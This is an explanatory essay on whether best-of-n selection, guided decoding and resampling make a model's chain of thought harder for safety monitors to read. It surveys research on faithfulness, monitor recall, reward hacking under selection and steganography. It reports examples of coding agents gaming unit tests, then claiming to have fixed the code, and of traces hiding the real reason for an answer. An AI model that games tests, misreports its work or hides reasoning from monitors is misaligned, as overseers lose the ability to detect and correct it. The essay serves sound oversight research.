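# Does optimization at inference time make a model's reasoning harder to monitor?

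## Reasoning traces, monitors and computation at inference

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. On hard problems, most current models write out some working before answering. This working is called the chain of thought, or reasoning trace. Developers adopted the practice because it makes models better at difficult tasks. It also helps safety researchers, because a person or a second model can check the trace for signs that the first model is cheating or lying.

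Many systems now use extra computation when answering a question. They generate several reasoning traces and keep the one that scores best on some measure, or they steer the model's words as it produces them. Both methods are forms of inference-time optimization, where "inference" means running a trained model. They do not change the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Researchers disagree about whether these methods give a monitor worse evidence, and few experiments have tested this directly.

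### How a monitor reads a trace

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, gives two reasons to expect useful evidence in a reasoning trace. The first, necessity, follows from the design of Transformers, which nearly all frontier models use. A Transformer processes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and information can get from a late layer back to an early one only through a token that the model writes and then reads again. A long enough chain of serial steps must therefore pass through the written text at some point. The second reason is propensity, the tendency of models to write out their reasoning even on problems they could solve without it. Korbak and colleagues consider propensity the weaker reason, and they concede that even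 on a hard task the incriminating part of the reasoning may stay in the model's internal activations while the text looks harmless.

The way developers train reasoning models also helps monitors. In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, developers mostly reward the final answer rather than the trace. A trace can therefore contain material that the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat.

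A monitor is usually a second language model instructed to flag suspicious cases. When it flags one, the surrounding system can block the action, replace it with a safer one or pass it to a human reviewer. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study that supplies much of the field's current vocabulary, distinguishes monitors by their input. Some receive only the trace, some only the actions (the commands the agent runs and its final answer), and some everything.

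In one of their test cases, a coding agent receives a programming task with a requirement that no honest solution should be able to meet, such as an extremely short running time. If the unit tests (small programs that check the code) pass anyway, the agent has almost certainly tampered with something. In one run, the trace contains a plan to trick the test and the remark that "monkey patching time within solution is arguably cheating". Monkey patching means replacing a function while the program runs, here one that deals with time. In another run, the agent also games the tests, but its trace contains no mention of doing anything wrong, and it tells the user that it has implemented the fix. A monitor that reads only traces would catch the cheating in the first run and very probably miss it in the second, while a monitor that also reads the code might catch it in both.

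### Monitorability, faithfulness and legibility

By monitorability, Guan and colleagues mean how reliably a monitor can work out whether an agent's behaviour has some particular feature, such as gaming a test. The *Technical primer* (2026) of AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses the word a little more broadly, for how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, its outputs and any other evidence. Under either definition, monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that writes an accurate account in French for a monitor that knows no French and so cannot use the information in it. Calling a model "monitorable" is therefore not very informative without specifying the monitor, the evidence it receives and the behaviour it looks for.

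Faithfulness is how far the written reasoning reflects what actually determined the answer. Researchers can't measure it directly, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation as a chain of reasons. Instead, they add something to the prompt that could change the answer and check whether the trace mentions it. For example, they might add to a multiple-choice question that a Stanford professor favours option D. Suppose the model then switches from B to D, and its trace works carefully through the chemistry without mentioning the professor. The trace is easy to follow but unfaithful, because it omits the real reason for the switch.

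Such omissions are well documented, but how much they prove about faithfulness is contested. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) summarises earlier work in which the order of the answer options, or demographic details in the prompt, influenced models' answers but went unmentioned. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an omission is not enough to show unfaithfulness, since that conclusion assumes a model's internal computation could be cleanly described as a series of steps. That seems a fair point about explanation, but it does little to help a monitor detect the use of a hint, because a trace that is merely incomplete gives the monitor no more evidence than a deceptive one.

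Legibility is only how easily a reader can follow the text. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use a language model to score it from 0 to 4. A trace can receive a full score even if it is confused or uninformative about the final answer, as long as a person can follow it. They separately score coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same output. To check the rater, they damaged good traces. When they deleted paragraphs or an important step, coverage fell while legibility often stayed high, as in the chemistry example.

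The method gave five reasoning models average legibility scores between 97% and nearly 100% of the maximum, and coverage scores between 95% and 99%, on hard problems that the models had solved. Emmons and colleagues say that these figures describe default behaviour and cannot replace tests against a model that is trying to evade its monitor.

An unfaithful trace can also be good evidence. Suppose the coding agent writes that it will patch the clock because the time limit must be a typing error, but this belief played no part in its choice and it would have patched the clock whatever the limit. The trace gives a false explanation, but it is still strong evidence of tampering. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) rely on this distinction in *Learning to Be Monitored*, where they train models to be easier to monitor without claiming to make them more faithful. METR, a research organisation that evaluates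 AI systems, takes a similar view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It asks whether traces hold enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, and its experiments suggest that they might. On this view, full faithfulness is a very demanding standard, and it is more useful to treat the trace as a scratchpad that the model uses for memory and planning.

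A trace can also be faithful without being monitorable. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) notes that a monitor may fail because the task is too hard for it to judge, even where the content of the trace is strongly represented in the model's activations. In its security experiment, a jury of language models fell short even though it could see the reference answer. A stronger monitor, or one with software tools, might have done better. An experiment on selection that finds a change in one property has therefore not yet shown a change in the other.

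### Counting what a monitor catches

Recall is the share of misbehaving cases that the monitor flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag, or one minus the false alarm rate. A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless, so Guan and colleagues multiply recall by specificity to get a single score. A coin-flipping monitor scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. They prefer this score to measures such as accuracy because it does not depend on how common the misbehaviour is. If recall and specificity are both 0.99, the score is about 0.98 whether one case in two is bad or one in a thousand.

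That independence is a virtue when the aim is to compare models. It hides something, however, when the aim is to judge a selection method, because selection can change how often the system misbehaves as well as how often the monitor notices. The undetected rate takes in both. It is the share of all delivered outputs that misbehave and escape the monitor:

undetected rate = misbehaviour rate × (1 − recall)

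Take 1,000 delivered outputs of which 20 misbehave, and a monitor with 80% recall. It flags 16 and misses 4, for an undetected rate of 0.4%. Now suppose that some selection method halves the misbehaviour to 10 cases but favours the subtler ones, so that recall drops to 60%. The monitor misses 4 again. A researcher who measured only recall would report that selection had made the system harder to monitor, and one who measured only misbehaviour would report a safer system. The users are exposed to exactly as much unnoticed misbehaviour as before. (These numbers are invented for the illustration.)

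At a false alarm rate of 5%, the same monitor would also wrongly flag 49 of the 980 harmless outputs in the first case, three times as many as it rightly flags. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens to flagged outputs. Human review of every flag is expensive, but Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor that flags too readily can still be useful where drawing another response from the model takes few resources.

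Measuring recall also requires knowing which cases are bad. When a model games tests, the outcome more or less shows it. For mathematics and physics, Guan and colleagues use problems whose correct solutions must pass through one of a few known theorems, and check whether the monitor can find one of them in the trace. Hidden influences are harder to identify, so the researchers run the same question many times with and without a hint and compare the answers. In their example, a model picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must then be responsible for at least (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85, or about 71%, of the hinted answers in the runs that included it, but nobody can tell which ones.

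Fu and colleagues calculate how this uncertainty affects recall. If *R* is that minimum share and *t* is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags, then the monitor's recall on answers the hint caused lies between (*t* + *R* − 1) / *R* and *t* / *R*, with zero and one as the outer limits. If the monitor flags 60% of the hinted answers in the example, its true recall could be anywhere from 43% to 85%. The two bounds are equal only when the model never picks the hinted option unprompted. An interval that wide could easily exceed the difference between two selection methods, so experiments with a low baseline deserve more weight.

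### Methods that select or steer

The simplest method is best-of-n. The system generates n complete responses to the same prompt, scores each, and returns the highest-scoring one. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues measured the possible gain in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, a Microsoft Research study of models that are now well behind the frontier. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o averaged 48% over single attempts. When a checker that knew the right answers picked the best of five attempts, the score rose to 74%, close to the 78% that the study's best reasoning model averaged in single attempts.

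That 74% is a ceiling, because a system in ordinary use has no answer key and must select by a proxy score, a measurable approximation of what its designers want. The proxy might be another model's rating or the model's own check of its work. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) obtained sustained gains using only random sampling and self-checking. They also found that models are weak at verification unless prompted carefully, and that chains of thought, though useful for reasoning, are harder to verify than other styles of output.

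Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, does not require scoring traces for quality. The system draws several traces and returns the final answer that most of them reach. The designer needs a separate rule for which of the agreeing traces, if any, to send to the monitor, because the vote selects only an answer.

Step-by-step search intervenes before the reasoning is finished. The system generates several candidate next steps, scores each partial line of reasoning, extends the promising ones and drops the rest, repeating this until it reaches an answer. The scorer is often a process reward model, which rates partial reasoning one step at a time.

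Guided decoding works at an even smaller scale, that of the individual token. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and guided decoding changes those probabilities before one is chosen. A rule may set some of them to zero, for example to force the output into a format that other software can read, or a score may raise or lower them. Unlike best-of-n, which picks among texts that the model generated unaided, guided decoding can lead to text that the model alone would almost never have produced.

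In automatic prompt improvement, a program rewrites the prompt in many ways, runs the model on sample tasks with each version, and keeps the version that scores best. The search normally ends before users arrive, but the model produces every later trace using the chosen prompt, which may have changed how the model sets out its reasoning. In a related technique, which Balachandran and colleagues call sequential scaling, a critic comments on an answer and the model tries again using the comment.

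Inference-time optimization is different from longer thinking. Many reasoning models have an effort setting, and at a higher setting the model writes a longer trace before it answers, but nothing outside the model compares candidates or discards any. The literature tends to call both "inference-time scaling" or "test-time compute", which makes them easy to confuse. Guan and colleagues, for instance, vary the agent's inference-time compute by changing how long it reasons, so their results are not direct evidence about best-of-n.

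Training also differs from selection because it uses a score to change the weights. Its effects therefore persist in every later response, while a selector's effects end when it is switched off. A developer can easily turn selection pressure into training pressure by training the model on the responses that a best-of-n procedure selects.

### What the score depends on

Methods with the same machinery can put very different pressure on a trace, according to what the selector scores.

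Optimization at inference time may score only the answer. For example, a coding system that keeps whichever candidate passes the most tests keeps or discards each reasoning trace along with its code, without evaluating the reasoning. Selection then affects the traces only indirectly, by favoring whatever kinds of reasoning tend to accompany high-scoring answers. If gaming the tests is one way to pass them, answer-only selection can deliver more gamed solutions without making any single trace less revealing.

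Selection at inference time may score the text of the trace, using a process reward model or a rule that prefers short or tidy reasoning. The wording then determines which traces are kept, so a trace that openly discusses a trick may score lower than one that reaches the same result in blander terms.

The score can also be a monitor's verdict. In the simplest case, the system redraws whenever the monitor flags a draft. Suppose again that the monitor has 80% recall, and that 2% of drafts contain misbehavior. Redrawing every flagged draft until one passes reduces that share to about 0.4% of delivered outputs. But the same monitor would catch none of the remaining cases, because each has already passed it. Its recall on delivered outputs is zero by construction, so measuring the remaining misbehavior requires a different monitor or an independent check of the outcome.

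### Why fragility is the worry

Korbak and colleagues describe trace monitoring as an opportunity that developers could lose. Traces are informative at present partly because, when training rewards only results, the text is shaped only by how useful it is in reaching them. Several developments could change that. Heavier reinforcement learning may let traces drift away from readable English. Developers may start to reward traces for being short or inoffensive, and the reasoning may then reflect less of how the model decides. Optimizing the final output can also alter the trace, because the same weights produce both. New architectures may carry out long reasoning internally, without writing it down. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body, also calls the opportunity fragile and lists commercial pressure among the things that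 could end it.

*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra model did less of its reasoning in visible text than its predecessors. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they scale. They base this on two imperfect proxies: how well models reason without a trace, and how far they can control what their traces contain. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK institute, finds that many of the properties monitoring relies on are already weakening.

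These warnings concern how developers build and train models. Korbak and colleagues ask which kinds of optimization pressure during training degrade monitorability, and they present sampling a new response after the monitor flags one as a way to use an imperfect monitor. But resampling is a form of selection, as is any method that keeps one trace and discards the others. Although selection cannot train a model to hide its reasoning, it can pick out traces that reveal little, which the model could already write, if the score happens to favour them.

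## The view that selection favours traces a monitor misses

The pessimistic view does not need a model that intends to hide anything, only one whose reasoning varies from one sample to the next.

On this view, every score a system can compute is imperfect, whether it comes from unit tests, another model's rating or a reward model (a model trained to predict how good people would find a response). Selecting the highest-scoring sample therefore tends to favour samples whose scores are too high. If a clean-looking trace raises the score, misbehaving samples that look clean will be selected more often than those whose traces reveal the misbehaviour, so a monitor will find less evidence in a selected trace than in a random one. Drawing more samples strengthens the effect.

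Few people dispute that scores are imperfect. Researchers have studied in some detail how selecting by an imperfect score leads to a winner whose score overstates its quality, and this inference holds, with qualifications that matter here. The supposition about clean-looking traces is different because it concerns particular scorers and models, so no general theorem could establish it.

### The winner's curse

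The tendency to pick overrated samples is called the winner's curse, a term from the study of auctions. When several companies bid on the same oil field, each using an estimate that is right on average, the highest bidder has probably made the largest overestimate, so it tends to overpay. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to best-of-n in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, arguing that the more candidates a system draws, the more likely it is that the winner's score is due to the scorer's mistake.

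Suppose the true quality of a model's responses and the scorer's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one. The highest-scoring of 16 responses then scores about 2.5 above average, but only half of that comes from quality and the rest is error. With 100 responses, the highest-scoring one is about 1.8 better than average, and its score overstates its quality by about 1.8.

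Both the overrating and the quality of the selected output grew with n. The winner's curse alone therefore makes a high score less trustworthy without making the output worse. The output gets worse only if an extreme score is stronger evidence of error than of quality.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out when that happens, assuming that true quality has an upper limit. If the errors are independent of quality and follow a bell curve, expected quality keeps rising with n. If large errors are somewhat more common (a Laplace distribution), it levels off. If very large errors are common enough (a heavy-tailed distribution such as Student's t), expected quality eventually returns to that of a random sample, because an extreme score then mostly reflects a very large error.

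Errors that depend on quality can do more damage. If the scorer is most erratic on bad responses, even normally distributed errors can make best-of-n do worse than choosing at random, because the highest scores come from the group with the widest spread. In one simulated failure of this kind, the score's rank accuracy, a measure of how well it orders responses, was still 0.83. Cheating could well produce such uneven errors, since a scorer might rate most honest attempts at a hard task about equally, while a gamed solution either fails outright or looks perfect. This is a conjecture that Gui and colleagues did not test.

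### A theorem about turning points

Khalaf and colleagues compare the proxy score, which they call the proxy reward, with the true reward: how good the output really is, by some standard that the system cannot apply at the time. They convert each proxy score into its percentile among the model's own outputs, u, on a scale from 0 to 1. A single random sample is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale, while the best of n samples falls on average at n/(n + 1). If r(u) is the average true reward of outputs at percentile u, the expected true reward under best-of-n is

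V(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du

The factor n · uⁿ⁻¹ is concentrated near the top of the scale. At n = 64, nearly half of all selected traces have scores in the top 1%.

Khalaf and colleagues define inference-time reward hacking by what happens as a developer makes selection stronger, for example by drawing more samples. The expected proxy reward rises, and so does the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of selected outputs has moved from the model's own. Reward hacking occurs if, beyond some point, both keep rising but the expected true reward stays lower than it was at that point. They call that point the hacking threshold.

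Their toy example has a true reward proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is the proxy reward percentile written as a fraction, scaled so that the maximum true reward is 1. The true reward climbs until about the 92nd percentile and drops to zero at the very top. By their formula, the expected true reward is 0.19 with one sample, 0.68 with 12 or 13, 0.32 with 80 and only 0.03 with 1,000. The proxy reward rises throughout, so somebody watching only that score would see steady progress.

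The main theorem is that, as selection gets stronger, the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. The theorem requires the true reward to be bounded and non-negative. Stronger selection must also shift probability towards higher scores, so that for any two strengths, the ratio of the stronger method's density to the weaker one's keeps rising with the score. The derivative of the log density with respect to the strength setting must be continuous and rising in the score. Best-of-n meets the conditions on selection, and so does Best-of-Poisson, a variant that Khalaf and colleagues introduce, in which the number of samples is random.

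Four patterns are then possible. Which one occurs depends on how the true reward behaves at the two ends of the score scale.

| Pattern | True reward at the lowest scores | True reward at the highest scores | Effect of stronger selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rising or flat | Rising or flat | Outputs keep getting better |
| Reward hacking | Rising | Falling | Better, then worse |
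| Reward grokking | Falling | Rising | Worse, then better |
| Immediate decline | Falling or flat | Falling or flat | Worse from the start |

Khalaf and colleagues titled the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", which overstates the result. Hacking is one of the four patterns, and it cannot occur if the true reward always rises with the score. The turning point may also fall at an n too large to run in practice, or below n = 1, in which case the first extra sample already lowers the true reward.

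The theorem as stated is also too strong. Suppose the true reward is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles and for the top 1%, and 0 for everything else. This reward is bounded and non-negative, yet its expected value changes direction twice. It starts at 0.41 with one sample, rises to 0.63 with three, falls to 0.29 with 25, then rises again to 0.63 with 100 and 0.99 with 500.

Gui and colleagues prove a version that does hold, in which the best-of-n curve has no more turning points than the curve of true reward against score rank. They reason that an extra sample changes the result only if it beats the current best, which after n draws is usually near percentile n/(n + 1). Increasing n therefore amounts to averaging the true-reward curve over stretches further and further to the right. Averaging can remove turning points but cannot add them, so the claim of at most one turning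 point is correct whenever the true reward has a single peak or a single trough.

The correction matters in practice because the effects of selection at one value of n are a poor guide to its effects at larger values. Gui and colleagues show that a fault in the top 0.1% of scores has almost no effect until n is on the order of 1,000, so a developer who has found best-of-32 harmless still knows very little about best-of-1,000.

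### How often selection backfires

In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues deliberately built the fault into the proxy. A small language model, Pythia-1.4B, wrote 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, and a reward model's ratings of them served as the true reward. The proxy matched the true reward except among the best summaries, where the researchers reversed it so that better summaries scored lower. As best-of-n chose from more samples, the true reward eventually fell. Even with only the top 5% reversed, ordinary best-of-n did worse than a softer rule that sometimes picks a lower-scoring candidate, starting at about 50 samples. The softer rule's expected reward was about 10% higher. The experiment confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how often real scorers are wrong in this way.

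In their second experiment, the researchers let the faults arise naturally. They used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, and treated an established reward model's scores as the true reward. They trained far smaller proxies, of 44 million parameters, on between 10,000 and 80,000 of that model's preferences, in some cases with 25% random noise in the labels. Some of these proxies produced the same rise and fall in true reward. When a proxy disagreed with the true reward from the outset, it was best not to select at all.

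Such proxies are tiny by current standards, but in their NeurIPS presentation Khalaf and colleagues also reported hacking with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters, on GPQA and on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. *From Curiosity to Caution* (ICLR 2026) likewise reports that performance degrades as n grows. In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues find that best-of-n with a reward model sometimes does worse than majority voting on reasoning problems.

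The best source on how often selection by reward score makes responses worse is Gui and colleagues' survey of 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of responses were at least as good as the average response. The six exceptions all came from the same code-writing task. On that task, correctness with one reward model peaked at two samples and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by 32. With three others, correctness fell from the first extra sample, including a drop of 7.6 points with the very large Nemotron-340B and 17.1 with InternLM2-7B.

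Results were similar with larger pools. Gui and colleagues tested four reward models on pools of 256 answers to each mathematics problem, and none showed a statistically supported downturn when given both the question and the answer. One did when given only the answer. Its results were best at n = 4 and 6 points lower at n = 256. Both conditions used the same pool of answers, but a change in the chat format may have contributed to the failure.

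In ordinary use, with reasonable reward models and moderate n, selection usually helps. The failures are concentrated in code, which is a concern for catching test-gaming because it also occurs in coding tasks. But Gui and colleagues counted wrong programs, which are not necessarily deceptive.

### An early experiment on reasoning

*best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning*, a short 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment closer to this question, because its scorer judged written reasoning. The author used a weak model, Zephyr 1.6B, to write many solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, then trained a classifier on about 15,000 pairs to tell reasoning that ended in a right answer from reasoning that ended in a wrong one. On new problems, the classifier picked the solution it rated highest out of n.

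As n increased, the share of correct answers often rose and then fell. At high n, the classifier was increasingly selecting bad reasoning that it had scored as good. This is a small-scale case of the pessimistic argument, but it leaves a large gap, because the experiment did not test whether a different reader would have spotted the errors.

In a second version, the score worked against its owner. The author combined the weak classifier's rating with the rating of a much better judge built from DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, giving the better judge a small negative weight:

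score = (1 − ε) × weak rating − ε × strong rating

When the weak classifier rated two solutions almost equally, this formula tended to choose the one that the better judge rated lower. Correctness had already dropped a good deal while ε was still close to zero, but the weak classifier's ratings had hardly changed. Using the weak classifier as the monitor would therefore have revealed almost none of the drop.

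The author presented these as quick results from a larger project that had changed direction, and warned against reading much into them. In practice, a scorer that imitates a weaker judge while secretly opposing it is rarely the main problem. The author had not trained such a scorer, only combined two ratings in a formula, and could not see why a developer would use an untrusted scorer when the signal used to train it was available. Mathematics is also a poor stand-in for reasoning that people find hard to evaluate. Best-of-n does not reproduce the dynamics of training either, but that matters less here because the subject is selection.

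### From worse outputs to missed misbehaviour

Apart from that second version, none of these results involves anything like a monitor. They can still be applied to one, because any bounded quantity can replace "true reward" in the mathematics. If we assign 1 to every output that misbehaves and escapes the monitor, and 0 to every other output, V(n) is the undetected rate. This rate increases with n if such outputs become more common as the score rises, and decreases if they become rarer.

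Recall takes slightly more work, since it concerns misbehaving outputs only. Take a monitor that plays no part in the selection. Let b(u) be the share of outputs at percentile u that misbehave, and let d(u) be the share of those that the monitor would flag. Under best-of-n,

recall(n) = ∫ d(u) b(u) uⁿ⁻¹ du ÷ ∫ b(u) uⁿ⁻¹ du

This is a weighted average of d(u), and a larger n moves the weight towards higher scores. If d(u) falls as the score rises, recall falls with n, as the pessimistic view predicts. If d(u) is flat, recall doesn't change with n, even if selection makes cheating more common. If d(u) rises, perhaps because the scorer gives higher scores to full explanations, which reveal more, selection makes cheating easier to catch.

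The answer therefore depends on the slope of d(u), which a researcher has to measure for each combination of model, scorer and monitor. There is some reason to expect d(u) to fall as u rises when the scorer reads the trace. Gui and colleagues cite a test of process reward models in which fluent but corrupted steps could keep a high score, so such a scorer can reward polish even when the content is bad. But a polished trace would not necessarily get past a monitor that was looking for a particular kind of misbehaviour.

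The closest experiment to the missing test is about safety filters. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) study systems that draw n responses, discard those that a safety model rejects, and return the remaining one with the highest reward. The filter is in effect a monitor that can block responses. Every returned response has passed the filter, so the share of returned responses that are unsafe is the undetected rate.

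Wachi and colleagues show in theory how drawing more samples can make a system more likely to deliver an unsafe response. Suppose that 1% of a model's responses are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe response that passes. The system then delivers an unsafe response at least 63% of the time with 100 samples and at least 99% of the time with 500. They also prove that this can happen even when the average errors of both the filter and the reward model are arbitrarily small, so good average accuracy does not guarantee protection.

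Selection can favour unsafe responses even when some safe ones score higher. In a simulation where 1% of responses were unsafe but passed the filter, and the reward model was five times as erratic on those as on the safe ones, the unsafe share of delivered responses rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192. The simulation is another example of the wide-spread case, with numbers chosen to make the effect clear.

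The effect was much smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, to each of 714 prompts from collections of harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 filtered the responses, and a separate classifier, which can also make mistakes, labelled which ones were unsafe. When a reward model called Beaver ranked the responses, the unsafe share of delivered responses rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. The rise was smaller with a second filter.

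The filter in this experiment judged responses rather than reasoning traces, and complying with a harmful request differs from gaming a test. But the experiment does isolate the score's influence, because Wachi and colleagues then replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, while keeping the responses, filter and safety labels the same. The unsafe share now fell as n grew, to 6.8% at 256 samples. Under both reward models, about 1.6% of delivered responses were unsafe because no safe candidate had passed the filter. In the remaining unsafe cases, which made up 11.7% of deliveries with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork, an unsafe response outscored a safe one that had also passed the filter.

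## The view that selection without retraining leaves reasoning readable

The optimistic view is that selection cannot teach the model a new way of writing, because the weights stay fixed. It can only change how common each kind of trace is. If a model's traces almost always describe openly what it is doing, a selector that chooses among a handful of them will rarely have a deceptive one to choose.

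Training has no such restriction. Changing the weights can make a model readily produce behaviour that the original model would almost never have shown, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*.

### A ceiling on rare traces

Let p be the probability that a single trace is of some particular kind, for example one that cheats without giving any sign of it. Best-of-n can return such a trace only if at least one of the n samples is of that kind. If the samples are independent, the chance that none of them is equals (1 − p)ⁿ, so

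probability that the selected trace is of that kind ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np

This argument doesn't depend on the score, so the limit holds for any scorer, even one that rewards concealment. A scorer that ranked every such trace above all others would reach 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ exactly. If a kind of trace appears once in a million single samples, it can make up at most about one in a thousand selected traces at n = 1,000. The table gives the limit for other cases.

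| Share of single traces | Ceiling at n = 8 | Ceiling at n = 64 | Ceiling at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0008% | 0.0064% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 6.2% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 47% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 57% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

*BOND* (2024), a paper on training models to imitate best-of-n, contains an exact formula that leads to the same factor of n. The formula multiplies the model's own probability of writing an output by a sum of n terms, none of them larger than one. No output can therefore become more than n times as likely. (Search that selects at every step applies such a factor repeatedly, so its ceiling rises much faster.)

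A developer can use the ceiling without knowing anything about the scorer. If the undetected rate is 0.01% on single samples, it is at most 0.08% under best-of-8, provided the monitor stays the same. However, the ceiling does not limit how far recall can fall. The monitor from the earlier example catches 80% of misbehaviour when 2% of outputs misbehave, which leaves 0.4% of outputs as undetected misbehaviour. With eight samples, that rate cannot exceed 3.2%. But a scorer that ranked hidden misbehaviour first and open misbehaviour last would remove almost all the cases the monitor can catch, and recall would fall from 80% to nearly zero.

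The ceiling is also only as accurate as the estimate of p. An auditor who reads 3,000 single traces and finds no hidden cheating can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.1%. At that rate, the ceiling for 64 samples is 6.2%. The value of p also varies between prompts. A ceiling calculated from the average p holds for the average over all prompts, because 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ flattens as p grows, but the ceiling for a prompt that often elicits hidden cheating is much higher.

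Redrawing only flagged outputs can change the output distribution even less. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, analyse a system that keeps drawing until a response reaches a set score. If a share w of drafts passes, each passing output becomes 1/w times as likely as before. The monitor in the example flags 1.6% of drafts if it raises no false alarms, so w is 98.4%. Redrawing then raises the share of undetected misbehaviour only from 0.40% to 0.41%. With a threshold that only one draft in a thousand passes, each passing output would become 1,000 times as likely.

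The factor of n also limits the error that an imperfect scorer can introduce. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge a scorer by how often it puts two random responses in the wrong order, and a selection method by its win rate, or how often the selected response beats a random one. One of their inequalities implies that, under best-of-n, the win rate by true quality differs from the win rate by the scorer's ratings by at most n times the ordering error. Suppose the scorer misorders 1% of pairs. With eight samples and no ties, the selected response wins 89% of comparisons by the scorer's ratings, so it must win at least 81% by true quality. With 100 samples, the bound allows a difference of 100 percentage points and therefore guarantees nothing.

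### How far the distribution moves

Researchers often describe the strength of selection by the KL divergence between the selected outputs and the model's own. For best-of-n,

KL divergence ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence, ln n − (n − 1)/n, is 1.20 nats for n = 8, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. This formula is the integral of n · uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n · uⁿ⁻¹) from u = 0 to 1, where n · uⁿ⁻¹ is the density of the selected output's score percentile u.

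Many earlier papers gave the formula as an equality, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Even if the system always returns the better one, the divergence is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as the number of samples, n, increases. The formula is close to the true divergence when the model is unlikely to write the same output twice in n draws. Long reasoning traces usually meet that condition, so the formula should be a good approximation for them.

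Best-of-8 is fairly mild in the sense that it moves the distribution by 1.20 nats, the same amount as keeping the best-scoring 30% of outputs and returning one of them at random. A shift of 3.17 nats is equivalent to keeping only the top 4%. Best-of-1,000 is much stronger, and its shift of 5.91 nats is equivalent to keeping only the top 0.3%.

The KL limit is a much weaker guarantee than the np limit because it is an average over all outputs. A retrained model could stay within 5.91 nats of the original and still produce a one-in-a-million kind of trace 48% of the time, if it changed nothing else. Best-of-1,000 has the same KL limit but can produce that kind of trace at most 0.1% of the time. This is perhaps the best mathematical argument for treating selection as safer than training, because limiting n rules out a large increase in one rare behaviour, which limiting the KL divergence of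 a training run does not.

A change can be harmful even when the divergence is small. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, one of which the scorer overrates. One policy moves 0.28 nats from the starting point and produces the overrated output 15% of the time, while another moves only 0.013 nats and produces it 40% of the time.

### When concealment is already common

The ceiling protects only against rare behaviour. If a model cheats without showing it in 5% of its traces, best-of-8 could deliver such traces up to 34% of the time and best-of-64 up to 96%. Wahi illustrates the difference with an artificial model with five possible outputs. In one version, the scorer gives its top rating to a poor output that the model produces 0.5% of the time. That output makes up only 4% of selections at n = 8, and moderate selection more than doubles the expected quality before the poor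 output takes over. In the other version, the top-rated output is worthless and the model already produces it half the time. It makes up 99.6% of selections at n = 8, and expected quality falls as soon as a second sample is added.

Hidden reasons for an answer may well resemble the second version. Experiments with hints have repeatedly found traces that leave out the hint that changed the answer, and such omissions take no unusual skill. The optimistic argument is more convincing for elaborate concealment, such as a carefully constructed false explanation, if a model rarely writes one by chance. A developer would have to measure how rare that is for each model.

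### Hidden codes

Steganography means hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text. If a model could do this in its reasoning, it might use what reads as an innocent discussion of chemistry to work out something else. The trace would then be almost useless to a monitor, even though it was fully legible.

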